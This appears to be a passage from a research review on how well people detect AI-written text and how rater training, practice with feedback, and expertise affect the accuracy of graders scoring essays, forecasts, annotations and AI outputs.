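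Recent studies of less selected groups mostly find low accuracy. In *TURING* (2026), 214 people judged texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time, with almost no improvement during the task. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 people couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human news. Those who reported more domain expertise did better, with a correlation of 0.35, so expertise may help more with news than it did with student essays. The exception is *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), in which 19 graders averaged 87.6% across nine languages, but that work began by early 2025 and so used older models.

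Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested five admissions officers on up to 100 real application essays each. Although the officers read application essays professionally, their ratings put a randomly chosen AI essay closer to the AI end of the scale than a randomly chosen human essay only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is also less certain here than in the other experiments which essays were AI-written, because the labels came from GPTZero, another commercial detector.

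### Authorship and correctness

People can recognise AI prose without knowing whether it is true. Russell and colleagues didn't examine factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important clue for their graders. Someone who notices that every quotation in a health article sounds the same has a good reason to suspect a chatbot wrote it, but can't tell from this whether the recommended dose is safe. The frequent users' success therefore shows that experience with the thing being judged can matter more than a professional credential, but not that these users would grade medical or legal answers well.

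Familiarity with chatbots might help with that job indirectly, if it teaches people where models tend to make things up. It could also undermine blind comparisons like GDPval's, because what people believe about a text's author can affect how they score it. In Isley and colleagues' study, admissions officers gave lower scores to essays they suspected were by AI, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and GPTZero's classification. The programme had banned AI, so some officers may have meant to penalise it. Readers of short stories had no such rule to enforce, but The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that they gave their highest ratings to AI stories when researchers had told them a person wrote them.

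## What training in evaluation adds

Practising on a few passages did little to help crowd workers recognise AI text. Most of the controlled evidence on training comes from outside AI, because exam boards, employers and intelligence agencies have trained people to make judgements for decades. Researchers have tested such training on people who marked essays, appraised managers or forecast political events. Some of this work is close to grading AI outputs, since marking an essay against written criteria is much like scoring a long chatbot answer. But training may not improve AI grading by the same amount.

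### Harsh markers and erratic markers

Exam researchers distinguish a marker's severity, which is how harsh they are compared with other markers, from their self-consistency, which is how predictably they apply their own standard. Suppose four essays deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. A harsh but consistent marker gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the exam board can correct every score by adding a point. An erratic marker gives them 3, 2, 5 and 4. The average is right, but adding or subtracting the same number of points from every score won't put the essays in the right order.

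Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, compared markers' scoring before and after training for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. Eight experienced and eight new markers scored overlapping sets of essays, 60 in all, for content, rhetorical control and language. A statistical model separated each marker's severity from the quality of the essays they received. Before training, the new markers tended to be harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, most markers were more consistent and the two groups were closer together, but individual markers still differed significantly in severity.

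The study had no untrained group, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement. Markers who were unusually erratic the first time would also tend to be less erratic the second time, even without training. The study measured agreement and consistency, so the results don't show whether the scores became more accurate.

Other research also suggests that severity is hard to change. Eckes, reviewing work on language exams, cites evidence that differences in severity survive training and can last as long as three years. *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* followed 115 trained markers across several sessions of an exam. The markers differed in severity, but only one changed significantly between sessions. Chance alone should have produced about six such cases, so the statistical test was probably not sensitive enough, but the markers do seem to have been stable.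 However, *Re-training writing raters online* found that both online and face-to-face retraining brought markers closer together in severity.

A grading project can correct for graders' severity without training them if they score some of the same outputs, but each criterion needs its own correction. Of the three psychiatrists who graded mental health answers, C was by far the harshest on boundaries and the most generous on harm. Raising all of C's scores to offset the harshness on boundaries would have moved the harm scores further from the other two psychiatrists' scores. Erratic grading is harder to correct afterwards, so it makes sense to aim training at consistency.

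### Half an hour of practice with answers

Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tested how well people with no real marking experience could score essays after a very short course. Forty-eight crowd workers read the scoring guide and scored 20 essays from 1 to 6. After each essay they learned the correct score, which came from the average of 16 experienced markers. This took 32 minutes on average.

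The practice was also an entrance test. An exact match earned three points and a miss by one level earned one. Anyone with at least 38 of the 60 possible points could continue. Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them went on to score another 100 essays without feedback. The table compares those 14 with the 16 experienced markers, who had each scored thousands of essays.

| | New markers | Experienced markers |
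|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the reference score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Variation due to the essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variation due to differences in severity | 5% | 10% |
| Leftover variation | 34% | 27% |

The new markers were a little noisier, but they differed less in severity, so a single new marker's score was about as reliable as an experienced marker's. The experienced group's higher correlation with the reference score is partly circular, because the reference was the average of their own scores. When Attali instead compared the scores with the writers' results on a test of reading and verbal reasoning, the two groups did about equally well. The new markers' scores were also less closely related to essay length.

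The 14 may already have been good judges of writing before their half hour of practice, since they were fewer than a third of those who started and Attali had no untrained group for comparison. Scores on the entrance test correlated at 0.73 with later accuracy, even though the weakest candidates had already dropped out. It may not matter much to a developer whether the exercise trains good graders or only identifies them. Twenty outputs with trusted scores would make a cheap entrance test for both experts and crowd workers.

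A much larger study suggests that marking experience and subject knowledge matter less than one might expect, at least for school English. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) had 359 people mark answers from GCSE English, an exam pupils in England usually take at 16. The markers were 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. Overall, the groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

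But any undergraduate knows far more English than the exam requires, so a history student marking a 16-year-old's essay is better prepared than a layperson grading advice on chemotherapy. Even in this study, some groups had trouble marking particular questions, and surface features such as the number of marks available didn't predict which questions those would be.

The most direct way to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of training is to train half of the experts and half of the non-experts. Attali describes a 1992 experiment by Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer that did this with ten teachers and ten non-teachers. Agreement was high within each of the four groups of five, but Attali points out that the figures don't measure agreement between groups. The untrained teachers could have applied a different standard from the trained non-teachers.

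### Teaching a shared standard

Employers have a similar problem when managers rate their staff. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed experiments on four kinds of training:

- Rater error training warns people about typical mistakes, such as leniency or the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every score.
- Performance dimension training explains the qualities on the rating form.
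- Behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and record what someone did before they judge it.
- Frame-of-reference training teaches a common standard through examples with known scores.

A typical frame-of-reference session takes about 45 minutes. The trainer hands out the rating scales, reads the definitions aloud and describes behaviour that would earn a high, average or low score on each. The trainees then watch a practice video of someone doing some things well and others badly, and rate that person individually. The trainer writes everyone's ratings on a whiteboard and the group discusses them. Finally, the trainer reveals the target score on each scale and explains the reasons.

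Norming sessions can lack this last step. Jafari and colleagues don't mention any target scores in the one they held for the psychiatrists.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the 1994 review with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest gains in accuracy was in telling people apart on a given quality, such as recognising which of several managers was the most decisive. Graders need the same skill to tell a developer which of several answers is the safest.

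In experiments, researchers randomly assigned 471 American undergraduates to 45 minutes of either frame-of-reference training or a general video about appraisal. The students then rated two managers, one strong and one weak, from recordings of a meeting with a subordinate. Both groups gave the strong manager similar ratings, but the untrained students were too generous to the weak one. The difference between the two managers accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings among trained students and 34% among untrained ones.

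Crowd workers made a similar mistake when they gave poor machine translations nearly the same scores as good human ones. If the two cases are alike, graders need to practise mainly on bad outputs. But the experiments used only two videos, so something else about the weak manager could have caused the result. The untrained group also had no practice video, so the difference may come from practice more than from the standard.

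In this research, "accuracy" means closeness to a target score set by a panel. For the two videos, three graduate students with assessment experience rated each manager separately and then talked until they agreed. The experiments therefore show that people can learn to apply a panel's standard in under an hour. If that standard is wrong, the training will teach everyone who takes it the same mistake.

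### Warnings, lectures and feedback

Warning people about their errors seems to work badly. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training on the Accuracy* (Stamovlis, 1990), a thesis on staff appraisal, cites earlier findings that rater error training is less effective at improving accuracy than frame-of-reference training and gives people new biases. For example, someone taught to avoid the halo effect may vary an employee's scores even when the employee is good at everything.

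One experiment randomly assigned 108 people to different kinds of training. Warnings about errors reduced the halo effect without making ratings more accurate. Training in accurate rating improved accuracy, but less so when combined with the warnings. Telling graders of AI outputs to use the whole scale or be less lenient could easily reduce accuracy in the same way when most of the outputs are good.

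Frame-of-reference training may be useful because of the practice rather than the explanation of the standard. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the two separately, with a stricter control group than earlier studies had used. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching the content of the standard increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy. A project that judged its training by agreement alone would therefore have wrongly credited the explanation instead of the practice.

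### Short training for forecasters

Forecasting provides a firmer test because researchers can check forecasts against events rather than a panel's judgment. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested training in the geopolitical tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, then asked them for the probability of events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

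The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and to average independent estimates. It also covered common biases and explained how the Brier score rewards calibration.

In tournaments over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. For comparison, a grader who always reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.25. An improvement of 6% to 11% would lower that score to between 0.235 and 0.223. The grader could achieve this by reporting 86% or 81% confidence instead of 90%, without judging any answer more accurately. The gain is modest, but well worth an hour of training.

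The benefit seems to have lasted for months, since each tournament ran for about nine months. It is less clear whether it lasted for years, because returning forecasters stayed in the same group and, according to *Better forecasting*, which summarises the project, the trained ones received further training each year. The analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. If the training put off less committed volunteers, those who remained would have looked better than the control group even if they had learned nothing. Two-thirds of the forecasters had some graduate education and all had chosen to take part, so tired graders on piece rates might gain less.

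Feedback also improved calibration in several experiments that Chang and colleagues cite, including work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff from 1980. Chang and colleagues note that merely telling people about biases is the cheapest method and the least effective.

A developer could give graders this kind of feedback by mixing in outputs whose correctness is already known. If a grader reports 90% confidence on 40 of these and is right about 28, the developer can show them that they are right only about 70% of the time when they report 90%. A fair test needs dozens of outputs. With 40, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is just small enough to show that this grader is overconfident. With ten, it would be about 28 points, and seven right answers could be bad luck.

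### Training people who are already experts

Most of this research used students or volunteers. Experts might gain less from training, because they have less to learn or because they already have firm standards. Among 20 people who score spoken English, the experienced ones benefited less from a training programme than the newcomers. Yet the psychologists who proposed frame-of-reference training expected it to be most useful for people with idiosyncratic standards, which many experts have.

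In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to rate trainees who were stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on how well the tools worked.

The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from training, though surgeons may not need help to recognise a good knot. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them would often miss an effect smaller than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a training course.

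None of the studies of AI grading described so far randomly assigned experts to training or no training. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study, who graded conversations about suicide, received training and feedback and agreed well, but they also used a detailed form and had the same employer. A fairly simple experiment could isolate the effect of training. A developer could give half of a group of 60 physicians an hour of practice on answers with planted errors, then compare how many new planted errors each half catches.

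### A semester of theory

Two recent studies show that neither taking a long course nor claiming expertise guarantees good judgement. Participants in both studies labelled human language rather than grading AI outputs, but the tasks are similar because in each, people apply written definitions to text and someone checks the result.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) taught 24 linguistics students a theory of evaluative language for a semester, with homework and practice in pairs. The students then read transcripts of TED talks and decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation, and if so whether it was about emotion, a person's behaviour or the quality of a thing. Two students labelled each talk. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and three language models did the same task.

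The table shows average agreement by Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Any evaluation | Emotion | Behaviour | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| A model and the senior researcher | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

All these figures are low, but every model agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on the three types of evaluation. The comparison isn't quite even, because the students' figure also includes their disagreements with each other, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap. If alpha for three people is roughly the average for the three pairs, a single student's agreement with the researcher was about 0.26 on emotion, 0.15 on behaviour and 0.28 on quality. The models had another advantage, because Imamovic and colleagues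 chose their prompt by testing three versions against the senior researcher's labels.

On talks about entertainment, the students agreed with each other unusually well about which sentences were evaluative, but their agreement with the senior researcher was among the lowest for any topic. Each pair of students had apparently settled on its own interpretation. But the reference standard was a single researcher's judgment, so the students could sometimes have been right.

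The study had no untrained group, so the students might have done even worse without the course. Some of their mistakes came from the guidelines. One speaker said that biologists get furious with him because "we have absolutely no evidence for life beyond Earth yet". One student labelled the fury and the other labelled the claim about evidence, and the guidelines didn't specify which to choose. Imamovic and colleagues also blame tiredness, weak English and unfamiliar topics.

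The semester of training is hard to compare with the half hour in Attali's experiment, because the theory the students learned is much harder to apply than an essay scale, and nobody removed the weaker students before measuring the results. The crowd workers also saw the correct score after every essay, while the students mainly learned the theory and discussed difficult examples in class. The comparison still fits the evidence that practice with feedback matters more than explanation.

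### Experts by their own description

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, one particular person or nobody in particular. Everyone read a 250-word explanation and saw ten practice examples, then labelled 48 comments. Hartmann's own labels served as the reference standard and agreed well with a colleague's (kappa 0.83).

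| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who listed expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other online workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The online workers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't. Hartmann suspects this is because the recruitment site, Prolific, used the category "English language", which doesn't clearly mean linguistics. The online workers were native speakers and the local students weren't, so fluency can't explain the students' higher score.

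Their lead could still be due to chance (p = 0.104), and Hartmann had picked them for their good results in linguistics. Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the subject of the task. The study therefore gives some support for choosing people by demonstrated ability, but it doesn't test the effect of training, since all three groups received the same short introduction.

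AI developers recruit many of their experts through the same site. A profile that lists a field may show very little about how well the person can judge work in that field. An entrance test like Attali's would be a better guide.

### Problems that practice can't fix

Practice with feedback should help most when a grader already has the knowledge to reach the right verdict. Someone who misreads a proposal, uses a scale backwards or gives estimates of 90% too often can improve as soon as they learn of the mistake. Some of the disagreement among the AI safety researchers came from mistakes like these, though discussion in pairs didn't reduce their disagreement overall.

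A grader who doesn't know that two drugs interact won't learn it from practice on a rating scale. A trainer can teach the interaction as a rule, but that knowledge comes from whoever wrote the rule. Training can therefore let generalists do more of the routine work, but it doesn't replace an expert for catching errors that nobody expected.

Conflicts of value are harder still, because frame-of-reference training requires a target score. An exam board is entitled to set one because it decides what its exam rewards. For the psychiatrists, someone would first have had to settle the dispute over disclaimers. Training A and C on that decision would probably have made them agree, but the developer would then no longer have seen their disagreement. A developer could keep a record of such disagreements by having graders score some outputs before any training and saving those scores.

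Good training can also hide mistakes in the instructions. Hartmann's instructions were to label "they" as plural when it refers to "everyone" or "no one". Many participants ignored this and chose the label for a "they" that refers to nobody in particular, which followed more naturally from the rest of the definitions. These answers counted as errors, but they led Hartmann to revise the scheme. The language models tended to follow the instructions as written, and well-trained graders would probably have done the same.
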